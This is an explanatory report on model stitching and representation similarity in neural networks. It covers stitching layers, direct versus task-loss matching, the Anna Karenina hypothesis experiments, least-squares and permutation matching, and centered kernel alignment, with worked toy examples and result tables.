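# Model stitching and representation matching: replacing parts of a trained neural network

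## What it means to replace part of a trained network

Model stitching joins parts of two trained neural networks into one. A researcher keeps the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, puts a small map between them, trains only that map, and measures how well the combined network performs. Representation matching is the wider practice of training a map, or a whole new component, to reproduce the numbers a network computes internally. Engineers use these methods to reduce the computation a network needs or to combine networks, while researchers use them mostly to find out whether a network's features are self-contained enough for another network to use, or work only with the layers that were trained alongside them.

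### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation full of adjustable numbers, its weights. The calculation runs in steps, the layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. A network g with m layers is a chain of functions:

g = gₘ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁

The sign ∘ means "applied after", so g₁ acts first, on the raw input. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input. They form a vector with one entry per neuron, which papers also call the layer's representation of the input. The activations for many inputs form a matrix with one row per input.

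Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. Freezing a layer means keeping its weights fixed during this process. The error signal still passes back through a frozen layer to earlier trainable layers, and stitching relies on this.

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and outputs a grid of positions, with a vector at each position that has one entry (a channel) per filter. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), or an image into patches, and keeps a vector for each. Its attention components move information between tokens. They compute queries Q, keys K and values V from the tokens' vectors and output softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax turns scores into positive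 weights that sum to one. Each token receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query fits each key. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) components process each token separately. They multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and multiply by another matrix. Attention and MLP components both add their output to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream, which every later component reads.

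### Joining old parts, or training a new one

Cut a network g at some layer and it falls into two pieces, g = g_after ∘ g_before. Cut another network f the same way. The stitched network is

h = g_after ∘ T ∘ f_before

This report follows *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) in calling the network f, which supplies the activations, the "source" and the network g, which takes over after the cut, the "receiver". Other papers call them the front and end models, or the bottom and top models. The stitching layer T is the only part that is trained. It is nearly always affine, T(a) = Wa + b, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. In a convolutional network, the same affine map is applied at every position of the grid (a 1×1 convolution), and in a transformer it is applied to every token. For a twelve-layer vision transformer with 768-entry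 vectors, W has about 590,000 parameters, compared with about 85 million in the whole network.

The other kind of replacement needs only one trained network. It removes a component from the middle of g and puts a new module N in the gap, giving g_after ∘ N ∘ g_before, where g_before and g_after now mean everything before and after the gap. N then learns to reproduce what the old component did, with the original g as the guide network. This is a form of distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs or internal activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) describes distillation as a way to encourage functional similarity between a student network and its teacher.

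Success with stitching and success with a replacement module support different conclusions. Both halves of a stitched network finished training before being joined, so good performance at least hints that they already had something in common. A replacement module had no features of its own beforehand. If it works, a different mechanism could learn the old component's job from examples of inputs and outputs, which is evidence about the job more than about the features.

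### Why the halves do not simply plug together

A simple example shows why a stitching layer is useful. Suppose f and g are two networks that take a number x and return it unchanged. Each has two hidden neurons, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). In g, the neuron computing max(0, x) comes first, and the output layer subtracts the second neuron's value from the first. In f, the neurons are in the opposite order, and the output layer subtracts the first neuron's value from the second.

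For x = 3, the hidden activations of g are (3, 0) and those of f are (0, 3). Both networks output 3. Feeding the activations of f directly into the output layer of g gives 0 − 3 = −3, and the sign is flipped for every other input too. The join fails even though the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. A stitching layer that swaps the two entries restores the correct output for every input.

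Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that swapping neurons together with their weights is the standard example of a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. According to *Find the Lady* (2023), anyone who reorders the neurons of one layer must also reorder the incoming weights of the next layer to match, or the output will probably change. A hidden layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits, so two training runs from different random starts have no realistic chance of arriving at the same one. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, therefore rule out plugging part of one network into another without a map between them, even if the networks are identical except for neuron order.

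Reordering neurons is not the only way to change a network's activations without changing its output. With ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. One can also give g a third hidden neuron, say max(0, x − 1), with an outgoing weight of zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of such symmetries reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features. Using small networks that solve XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), it shows that when extra neurons are added, two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs, while networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. It also identifies conditions, including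 a preference for the smallest weights, under which this ambiguity disappears. The result shows what can happen, but not to what extent it does happen in ordinary training of large networks.

### Where to measure the match

If T is to make the activations of f usable by g, something has to define "usable". One option is to compare at the cut. Direct matching chooses T to minimise

the average over inputs x of ‖T(f_before(x)) − g_before(x)‖²

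where the double bars give the length of a vector. Direct matching needs no labels and never runs the receiver's later layers. For a linear T it does not even need gradient descent. If A and B are the activation matrices of source and receiver, the best map is A⁺B, with A⁺ the pseudoinverse of A (the nearest thing to an inverse that every matrix has). Balogh and Jelasity estimated their maps from just 100 images.

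Another option is to look only at the end. Task-loss matching chooses T to minimise

the average over examples (x, y) of L(g_after(T(f_before(x))), y)

where L is the loss and y is the correct answer, or alternatively the output of the intact receiver. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both versions of y and found that the results correlated very highly. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the two can behave differently.

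Between these lie the receiver's later layers. Write g_mid for the layers from the cut up to the receiver's last internal features, just before its output layer. Final-feature matching minimises

the average over inputs x of ‖g_mid(T(f_before(x))) − g_mid(g_before(x))‖²

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) proposes this because a small mismatch at the cut can grow as it passes through frozen layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues go further and penalise the mismatch at the cut and at every later layer up to the last features. They divide each term by the size of the target activations so that no layer dominates just because its activations are large.

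The toy network shows why it matters where the error is measured. Its output layer subtracts the second activation from the first, so an error of (0.1, 0.1) at the cut cancels out, while an error of (0.1, −0.1) shifts the output by 0.2. Direct matching scores the two errors the same because they have the same length. It also penalizes errors in the idle third neuron. No affine map can compute that neuron's activation, max(0, x − 1), from the two activations of f, so direct matching always measures a mismatch there, even though the output layer multiplies the activation by zero.

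Task-loss matching has the opposite fault, because it can accept a T that puts the receiver into a state it never reaches in normal use. If T swaps the two entries and then adds 100 to both, the output is still perfect because the hundreds cancel. But for x = 3 the receiver now gets (103, 100), while in the intact network at least one of the two neurons is always at zero.

This happens in real networks. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten convolutional networks and ten transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched layers of each network to layers of the same network. A similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Task-loss matching did so for 63.75% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24.17% in the transformers, while direct matching did so every time. Task-loss training started from the direct-matching solution, so it moved the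 stitching layers away from a good answer. Separately trained detectors could usually tell the resulting activations from the receiver's own, often perfectly.

Balogh and Jelasity still accept task-loss matching, but only as evidence that two layers are *not* similar, which seems right. If a map free to produce any activations cannot make the stitched network work, the source probably lacks something the receiver needs. The reverse holds for direct matching, where success is stronger evidence of a shared feature, but failure may come from differences that would not have affected the later layers' output.

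### How much the trained part may do

The test becomes worthless if T has enough capacity, meaning that it can learn a wide enough range of functions. If T were a deep network instead of an affine map, it could classify a picture as a cat from the source activations, then output whatever vector makes the receiver predict "cat". The join would succeed for almost any source that had not discarded the information in the picture.

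To check whether the stitching layer alone could explain good performance, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the source. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the loss or error of the stitched network minus that of the intact receiver. For example, if the receiver has 5% error and the stitched network has 8%, the penalty is three percentage points. With the untrained source, the penalty was high at deep cuts, so the stitching layer alone could not explain good performance there. The penalty was low at early cuts, so good performance when stitching after the first layer or two is weak evidence that the source has learned anything. They also tried retraining all the layers after the cut instead of training a small map, but the results could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

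Whether two layers count as similar depends on which maps are allowed between them. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that when one family of maps contains another, the larger family gives a similarity score at least as high. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks and found this ordering in every pair. Scores were lowest for maps that can only rotate or reflect the activations, higher for maps that can also change the overall scale, and highest for affine maps.

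No map, however large, can restore information that the source has discarded, so stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. The layers between an earlier layer and a later one are already a perfect map from the first to the second. Mapping back usually fails because those layers discard details. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that a claim of similarity needs a working map in each direction, and a single stitch provides a map in only one direction.

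A replacement module must be large enough to do the old component's work, so its capacity is less of a concern than how much of the surrounding network was also free to change.

### Modular, transferable, and what else could explain a success

In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) find no agreed definition of modularity and list properties that authors pick from, including replaceability, reusability, autonomy and functional specialisation. Replacement experiments mainly test replaceability. A part is modular in this sense if another part can take its place, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form and meaning. Bansal and colleagues mean something like this when they say networks have "a certain kind of modularity", because better layers can be inserted without retraining the whole network.

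A feature is transferable if another network can use it with little or no retraining. Researchers were already reusing features this way when Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured transferability layer by layer. They judged how general a layer's features are by how well they serve a task they were not trained for. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, but performance slipped at layer three and dropped further from layer four on.

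As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also copied a network's own lower layers, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on the same classes as before. The features suited the task, yet accuracy fell when the cut came in the middle of the network, most of all at layers four and five. The researchers attributed this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in a way that the upper layers could not relearn on their own. A transfer can therefore fail because of where the network was cut, even when the features suit the task.

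Feature transfer and replaceability can occur separately. Yosinski's experiment trained the upper layers from scratch, so it tested whether features transfer but not whether already trained upper layers could have used them. A new module that imitates an old one can replace it without any features being transferred.

Any successful replacement could have other explanations. The trained map may have done the computation itself, or pushed the receiver into unnatural states. The removed part may have mattered little, which is plausible wherever components only add to a running sum. Deleting the part without replacing it, and measuring how much performance drops, checks for this. The test may also have been too easy. When Almudévar and Ortega scored the same image networks on 20 broad categories instead of 100 fine ones, the layers almost always looked at least as similar, because the coarse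 task can be done without fine detail. Finally, retraining elsewhere in the network may have compensated for a bad fit. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, the control's mid-network drop in performance disappeared once the copied layers could train too.

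## Joining two image classifiers trained from different random starts

An image classifier trained twice from different random weights will usually reach about the same accuracy both times, but with completely different final weights. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the stitching layer to test whether two such networks hold different information or the same information in different forms. They called the joined networks "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network).

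Their receiver was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. They replaced its first few convolutional layers with the corresponding layers of three other networks, one also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of the two. The stitching layer was a 1×1 convolution, which they trained by task-loss matching on ImageNet pictures.

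They preferred the classification loss because of a related experiment, in which they trained linear maps to compensate for turning an image upside down. Matching the features directly worked better at the first two layers. From the third layer on, training with the classification loss gave much lower error, even though the features matched less closely.

The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each joined network got wrong. Intact AlexNet gets 43% wrong.

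| AlexNet layers replaced | ImageNet source | Mixed source | Places source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, which is close to random guessing among 1,000 classes. So even the worst join in the table, with 65% error, kept a good deal of usable information. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to its task.

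The ImageNet column is a useful baseline for the Places column. Replacing all five layers with layers from another ImageNet network lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points, while replacing them with Places layers lowers it by 22. That leaves roughly 15 points for the difference in training data, though the networks also differed slightly in structure. The top rows are weaker evidence than they look, because Lenc and Vedaldi did not try an untrained source, and Bansal and colleagues later found that very early layers can be stitched in with little loss of accuracy even from a network with random weights (see the previous section).

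### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test two opposing views of what training does. In the "snowflakes" view, each training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of any other run. The "Anna Karenina" view is that all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. Its name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, about happy families being alike.

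The Anna Karenina picture makes two predictions. Layers from one successful network should work in another, however each was trained, and layers from a better network should *improve* a worse one. Both are predictions about the stitching penalty. For a receiver g cut after layer ℓ, it is

penalty(ℓ) = min over T of L(g_after ∘ T ∘ f_before) − L(g)

where L is the loss or error on test data and T ranges over a fixed family of simple maps. If the penalty is zero or negative, the source's layers are at least as good for this purpose as the ones they replaced. (The paper prints "non-negative" at this point, which must be a slip.) In practice, the researchers find T by gradient descent on the training set and measure the penalty on the test set. If that training stalls, the measured penalty comes out higher than the true one.

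Most of the experiments used ResNets, convolutional networks built from blocks that each add their output to their input. The standard set-ups were an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. The stitching layer sat between two blocks and consisted of a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation before and after it. Batch normalisation rescales each channel and makes training easier without letting T compute anything new.

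### Different seeds, methods and labels

The simplest case is two networks that differ only in their random seed. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, using the standard ResNet-18, versions with half and double the width, a 164-layer ResNet, and a plain five-layer convolutional network. They also used a pair of vision transformers trained on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They stitched each pair at several depths, and the error never rose by more than about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

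This property is called stitching connectivity. For two trained networks f and g with L layers each, let Sᵢ be the network made from the first i layers of f and the remaining layers of g, joined by a trained stitching layer T. S₀ is g, S_L is f, and the networks in between form a chain from one to the other. f and g are stitching-connected if every network in the chain has a test loss close to that of g. For convolutional networks, the 1×1 stitching layer can merge into the convolution next to it, so every network in the chain has the same architecture as f and g.

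Bansal and colleagues conjecture that, for natural architectures and data, almost any two networks produced by the same training procedure are stitching-connected. This isn't guaranteed, because a network with more weights than it needs has exponentially many settings that fit its training pictures perfectly, even counting all reorderings of its neurons as one setting. Some of those settings could work by memorising individual pictures. If the conjecture holds, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step) consistently finds solutions with compatible internals. The direct evidence comes from two networks per architecture, so "almost any" is a guess, though the pattern held in very different architectures.

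Changing the training method is a harder test than changing only the random seed. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, three self-supervised methods that learn from images without labels. Only the final linear classifier in each network was trained with labels. They stitched the early layers of each into an ordinary supervised ResNet-50, and the penalty stayed within 5 percentage points at every depth. On CIFAR-10 they stitched SimCLR and supervised networks in both directions, and the penalty was at most 3 points, about the same as between two supervised networks with different seeds. The two-way result is stronger evidence of similarity because, as Almudévar and Ortega argue, a map that works in only one direction is weak evidence.

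Other source networks trained on worse labels. One learned only to tell animals from objects, and three trained with random labels on 10%, 50% or 100% of the pictures. When stitched into a normal CIFAR-10 network, the first half of each source network's layers worked as well as the receiver's own, except when all the labels were random. Later layers did depend on the labels. Coarse or noisy labels seem to be enough to produce good early and middle features, but entirely random labels are not.

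### Plugging in better layers

To test the second prediction, Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and stitched layers from each into a receiver trained on 10,000. The layers from the 25,000-picture network lowered the receiver's error. If the better network had learned completely different kinds of features, such as eyes and furry ears where the weaker one used patches of sky and horizontal lines, the receiver's later layers could not have used them.

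The extra training of T does not seem to explain the improvement. The 10,000-picture source also came with a trained stitching layer, but only the source with more data gave a clear gain.

The amount of data mattered most in the middle of the network. At the first few layers, all three sources did about equally well. Bansal and colleagues predicted from this that some layers should need only a few pictures to train. They trained a network on 5,000 pictures, froze about half of its layers, at the beginning and end, and trained the rest on the full dataset. Its accuracy came within two or three percentage points of a normally trained network's.

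Similarly, layers from wider networks improved narrower networks, but not vice versa. A symmetric similarity score could not have revealed this because it doesn't indicate which of two layers is better.

Longer training also helped. A ResNet-18 was saved after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data, and each version was stitched into the 80-pass one. The 160-pass version improved the 80-pass network, and the early layers settled sooner than the late ones. This supports the Anna Karenina picture less strongly than the other results do, because the three versions appear to come from a single run. Networks that share part of their training are much easier to join. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 5 passes, then made two copies and trained each for the rest of the 160 passes with different randomness. Joining the copies without a stitching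 layer gave errors between 9.0% and 13.4%, depending on where the networks were cut, compared with about 8.6% for the intact networks. Lenc and Vedaldi's unrelated networks failed almost completely when joined the same way.

Researchers still cite these experiments in support of the Anna Karenina picture, but with reservations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists Lenc and Vedaldi's and Bansal and colleagues' results as evidence that networks converge on similar representations, but adds that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how it is measured. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks with different training histories after 10,000 more updates of the same training. Their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, yet they disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, and a measure of the difference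 between their internal representations stayed clearly above zero. This counts against the strong claim that successful networks become identical inside, but is compatible with the weaker claim that a simple map can join them.

### Solving for the map

Csiszárik and colleagues studied the same question independently in the same year. They wanted to know in what way two networks are similar once stitching has shown that they are, so they examined the stitching layer more closely and asked whether one can find it without the task loss.

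For direct matching, one can solve for the map exactly. Let A and B again be the activation matrices of source and receiver at the cut. In a convolutional network, each position in each image supplies one row, and each channel is a column. A column of ones added to A takes care of the constant shift. The task is to find the matrix M that minimises

‖AM − B‖²

where the double bars now mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each column of M is an ordinary linear regression that predicts one receiver channel from all the source channels. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

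AᵀA M = AᵀB

If no column of A is a combination of the others, AᵀA has an inverse, and

M = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB = A†B

where A† is the pseudoinverse (written A⁺ in the previous section). If some columns are redundant, many matrices fit equally well, and A†B is the one with the smallest entries overall.

We can apply the formula to the two toy networks from the previous section. For the inputs 3 and −2, the source activations are (0, 3) and (2, 0), and the receiver's are (3, 0) and (0, 2). With these as the rows of A and B, A†B is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix performs the swap that repairs the join, and computing it uses only two inputs and no labels.

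Csiszárik and colleagues also solved two restricted versions of the problem. Both solutions use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S only rescales each coordinate. If M may only rotate or reflect, the best choice is UVᵀ, with U and V from the decomposition of AᵀB. If M may have rank at most k, meaning that its output depends on at most k numbers computed from its input, the best choice is A†B·VₖVₖᵀ, where Vₖ holds the first k columns of V from the decomposition of the fitted activations AA†B. The rotation did as well as the unrestricted map at later layers.

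### Direct matching against the task loss

Csiszárik and colleagues ran the comparison on three architectures, each time using two networks that differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training examples. Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer convolutional network, reaches about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-20 reaches about 92%. They trained Inception V1, a larger network, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They measured relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

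Task-loss matching came close to 100% at most layers of ResNet-20, and it worked throughout Tiny-10. The worst result was 80%, at the cut after the first convolution of ResNet-20. This is surprising because early layers stitched easily in the other two studies. Width may partly explain it, since this ResNet-20 has only 16 channels at that point, while Bansal and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 64. Csiszárik and colleagues found that stitching improved steadily as they made the ResNet wider.

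Direct matching did clearly worse than task-loss matching, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. It still did fairly well at nearly every layer of Tiny-10 and in the middle layers of ResNet-20. On Inception V1, its relative accuracy ranged from 98.7% to 99.98%, compared with 99.8% to 100.1% for task-loss matching.

The Inception figures make both methods look better than they are, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out. Most CelebA labels are unbalanced, so always guessing the more common answer already gives a relative accuracy of 87.6%. Measured against that baseline, the worst direct match between two CelebA networks keeps about 90% of the receiver's advantage over guessing. Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched an ImageNet network into a CelebA one. At the last layer, task-loss matching gave a relative accuracy of 97.0%, which means it lost about a quarter of the advantage over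 guessing.

Direct matching does worse partly because it also penalises harmless errors, as in the toy networks. In Tiny-10 the cut came just before a ReLU, so an error in a value that stays negative doesn't affect later layers. Csiszárik and colleagues gave more weight to large activations and got significantly better accuracy from direct matching. Weighting activations by how strongly they affect the output did not help consistently.

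The least-squares map is still a good starting point for task-loss training. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers between Tiny-10 networks from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. A plausible reason is that a least-squares start gives the receiver's frozen layers inputs close to the ones they trained on, so the error signal passing back through them is informative. *Convergent Learning* (2015), which trained maps between networks without using the receiver's later layers, also found that training got stuck, and had to keep to the shallowest layers.

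### Are single neurons the units?

*Convergent Learning* also asked, more specifically, whether reordering the neurons of one network could line them up one-to-one with those of another. If so, neurons would be the natural parts to exchange, and the stitching layer would only need to reorder and rescale them.

Csiszárik and colleagues tested this by forcing the stitching matrix M to be sparse. They added a penalty, α times the sum of the absolute values of all entries of M, which pushes entries towards zero, and then set the smallest ones to exactly zero. A larger α leaves fewer connections. On Tiny-10, accuracy with direct matching stayed high until about 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, and then fell sharply. With task-loss matching, it declined more slowly.

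In Tiny-10's widest layers, which have 64 channels, a one-to-one match would make more than 98% of the matrix entries zero. Direct matching failed well before that point, when each receiver channel still drew on roughly 6 to 13 source channels. So neurons in the two networks correspond in small groups, and a single neuron can't be swapped on its own.

Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitching layer to rank 4, 8 or 16. At the same rank, maps trained on the task loss outperformed the least-squares solution, which keeps the directions that account for the most variation. Some directions with little variation evidently matter a lot to the receiving network's performance.

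However, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) matched networks only by reordering their neurons. One of its methods solves the same least-squares problem with M restricted to permutations, and another compares weights instead of activations. After the neurons of one ResNet were reordered to match those of another, both trained independently on CIFAR-10, the two networks' weights could be averaged in any proportion without a rise in loss. This would be hard to explain if neurons had no one-to-one correspondence at all. But the ResNet-20 was 32 times the usual width, and the method does worse in narrow networks. A wider layer offers more candidates for each match, so Tiny-10's 16 to 64 channels may have been too few.

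Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a counterexample in which no reordering of units can align the solutions to a task. Gradient descent does not seem to find such solutions in practice. This fits Bansal and colleagues' view that compatibility comes from the training procedure rather than the architecture.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a result that connects the two kinds of match. Suppose an exact affine map joins two networks at one layer and another exact affine map joins them at the next. Between the two layers sits a ReLU, and each ReLU puts a bend in the network's response at the point where its neuron's input crosses zero. An affine map cannot create or remove a bend, so the bends in both networks have to coincide, which forces the neurons to match one-to-one up to scale. The proof covers only neurons that the task really uses. The guaranteed share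 of matched neurons is at least

(neurons the task needs at that layer) / (neurons the layer has)

When a task needs every neuron in the network, the guaranteed match is 100%. Real networks usually have spare neurons and match only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theorem to approximate matches, but the guaranteed match is small for a layer much wider than its task needs. This is a lower bound, so it is consistent with the good matches that Ainsworth and colleagues found in very wide networks, but it does not explain them.

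### What the controls ruled out

Bansal and colleagues see a "certain kind of *modularity*" in neural networks, based on the experiments with more data, longer training and greater width. They always exchanged the whole front of a network, from the pixels up to the cut, and did not exchange pieces from the middle. The receiving network had the same basic design and was trained on the same kind of pictures.

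The main control on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was an untrained source network, which showed that the stitching layer T was not solely responsible for the results at deep cuts. Varying T's filter size from 1×1 to 9×9 made almost no difference to the error. The network trained on purely random labels had been fully trained, but its layers still stitched poorly, so the result depends on what the source learned and not only on whether it was trained.

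The source may still have the right information in a different form, which T converts into activations that the receiver happens to classify correctly. Testing this would require a source that solves the same task in a recognisably different way, or a check on whether the converted activations resemble the receiver's own. There is reason to worry, because Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that even layers far apart in small ResNets can be stitched with high accuracy.

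Csiszárik and colleagues' direct matching partly closes this gap, because a map fitted without the receiver's later layers cannot exploit them. Where direct matching gives good accuracy, as in most of Tiny-10 and the middle of ResNet-20, an affine map can recover the receiver's features from the source's with a small error. At the layers where only maps trained on the task loss gave good accuracy, it is unclear whether the two networks learned the same thing.

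## Scoring the match between two layers with centered kernel alignment

Stitching compares two layers by fitting a map between them and running the result through the receiver. A similarity index is quicker and needs no training or receiver. It takes the two layers' activation matrices for the same inputs and returns one number for how similar they are. The most popular index for neural networks is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Csiszárik and colleagues chose for their experiments because it had done so well on one simple test.

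### Finding the corresponding layer

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed testing a similarity measure on networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their random seed. The fifth layer of one network should resemble the fifth layer of another more than it resembles the third or the eighth. They trained ten copies of Tiny-10, the ten-layer convolutional network from the previous section, on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they found the highest-scoring layer in each of the other copies and counted how often it was at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

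| Index | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The top four rows belong to one family. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other layer's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as neurons in the narrower layer. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

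CCA can choose the weights freely, so its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either layer. An affine stitching layer could also undo such a transformation. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that an index with this invariance cannot tell wide layers apart. If layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no input's activations are a linear combination of the other inputs' activations, then all of them get the same score when compared with a given layer.

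For example, suppose we record the responses of a layer's three neurons to four inputs and subtract each neuron's mean. If the three neurons are linearly independent, weighted sums of them can produce any pattern of values over the four inputs that averages to zero. The same is true of any other layer with three independent neurons, so CCA gives perfect correlations between the two layers, whatever their neurons respond to. This is common in convolutional layers, because they have a neuron for every channel at every position, and some have more neurons than the training set has images.

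CCA also gives equal weight to directions in which the activations barely vary and directions in which they vary most. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) therefore drops the lowest-variance directions before computing correlations, and PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) weights each correlation by how much of the layer it accounts for. Neither change was enough here. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs for SVCCA, and none identified which layers corresponded.

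The score in the linear regression row is based on the direct matching from the previous section. It is the share of one layer's variance that a least-squares map from the other layer can explain. This score identified the right layer less than half the time, so a good least-squares fit is poor evidence that two layers are at the same stage of processing, at least in networks whose layers differ greatly in width.

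On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every index passed the test, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. So the table shows that CCA breaks down on wide and uneven layers, not that it is useless everywhere. (Balogh and Jelasity reran the layer-identification test in 2025, which the next section covers.)

### How the score works

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of the two layers. The layers may have different numbers of neurons, but the inputs must be the same and in the same order.

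The calculation first centres the activations by subtracting each column's mean, so that only differences between inputs count. It then computes XXᵀ, which contains the dot product of the activation vectors for each pair of inputs. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. YYᵀ contains the corresponding dot products for the other layer. Both matrices have one row and one column per input, so they can be compared even if one layer has 64 neurons and the other has 2,048.

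Next, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The sum is large if the pairs that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other. It is equal to ‖XᵀY‖², where the double bars again mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries (the Frobenius norm). Finally, divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that multiplying all activations by a constant makes no difference:

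CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables when each is read as one long vector (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*). The "kernel" in the name is the rule for comparing two inputs, which here is the dot product. A rule that gives more weight to close neighbours did about equally well in most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments.

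Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in a layer with two neurons. The columns already average to zero, so they need no centering. In the table XXᵀ, the entry for each input with itself is 1, with its opposite is −1, and with each of the other two is 0. Eight entries are therefore 1 or −1, and the size of the table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √8.

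Now rotate all four points by 45 degrees, which gives roughly (0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, −0.7), (−0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The dot products do not change, so the two tables are identical and CKA is exactly 1. But a receiver could not use the rotated activations as they are. If its next layer reads off the first coordinate, it now gets 0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0.7 instead of 1, −1, 0 and 0.

If we triple the first coordinate instead of rotating the points, the first two inputs become (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and their four entries in the table grow from size 1 to size 9. Multiplying matching entries in the old and new tables and adding the products gives 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40. The new table has size √(4 × 81 + 4) = √328, so CKA = 40/(√8 × √328) = 40/51.2 ≈ 0.78. The score drops by more than a fifth, even though a stitching layer can undo the change exactly by dividing the first coordinate by three.

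CKA therefore ignores rotations, reflections and overall changes of scale, but it is sensitive to uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances for two reasons. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotating or reflecting the activations, so an index has to ignore it. Uneven stretching matters because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on those directions, so an index that ignores stretching misses this agreement.

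They also rewrote the formula to show that linear CKA is a kind of CCA in which each direction counts in proportion to the variance it explains. This weighting explains the 99.3%, but it also means a few high-variance directions can determine the score. In the last pooled layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, networks trained from two different seeds shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

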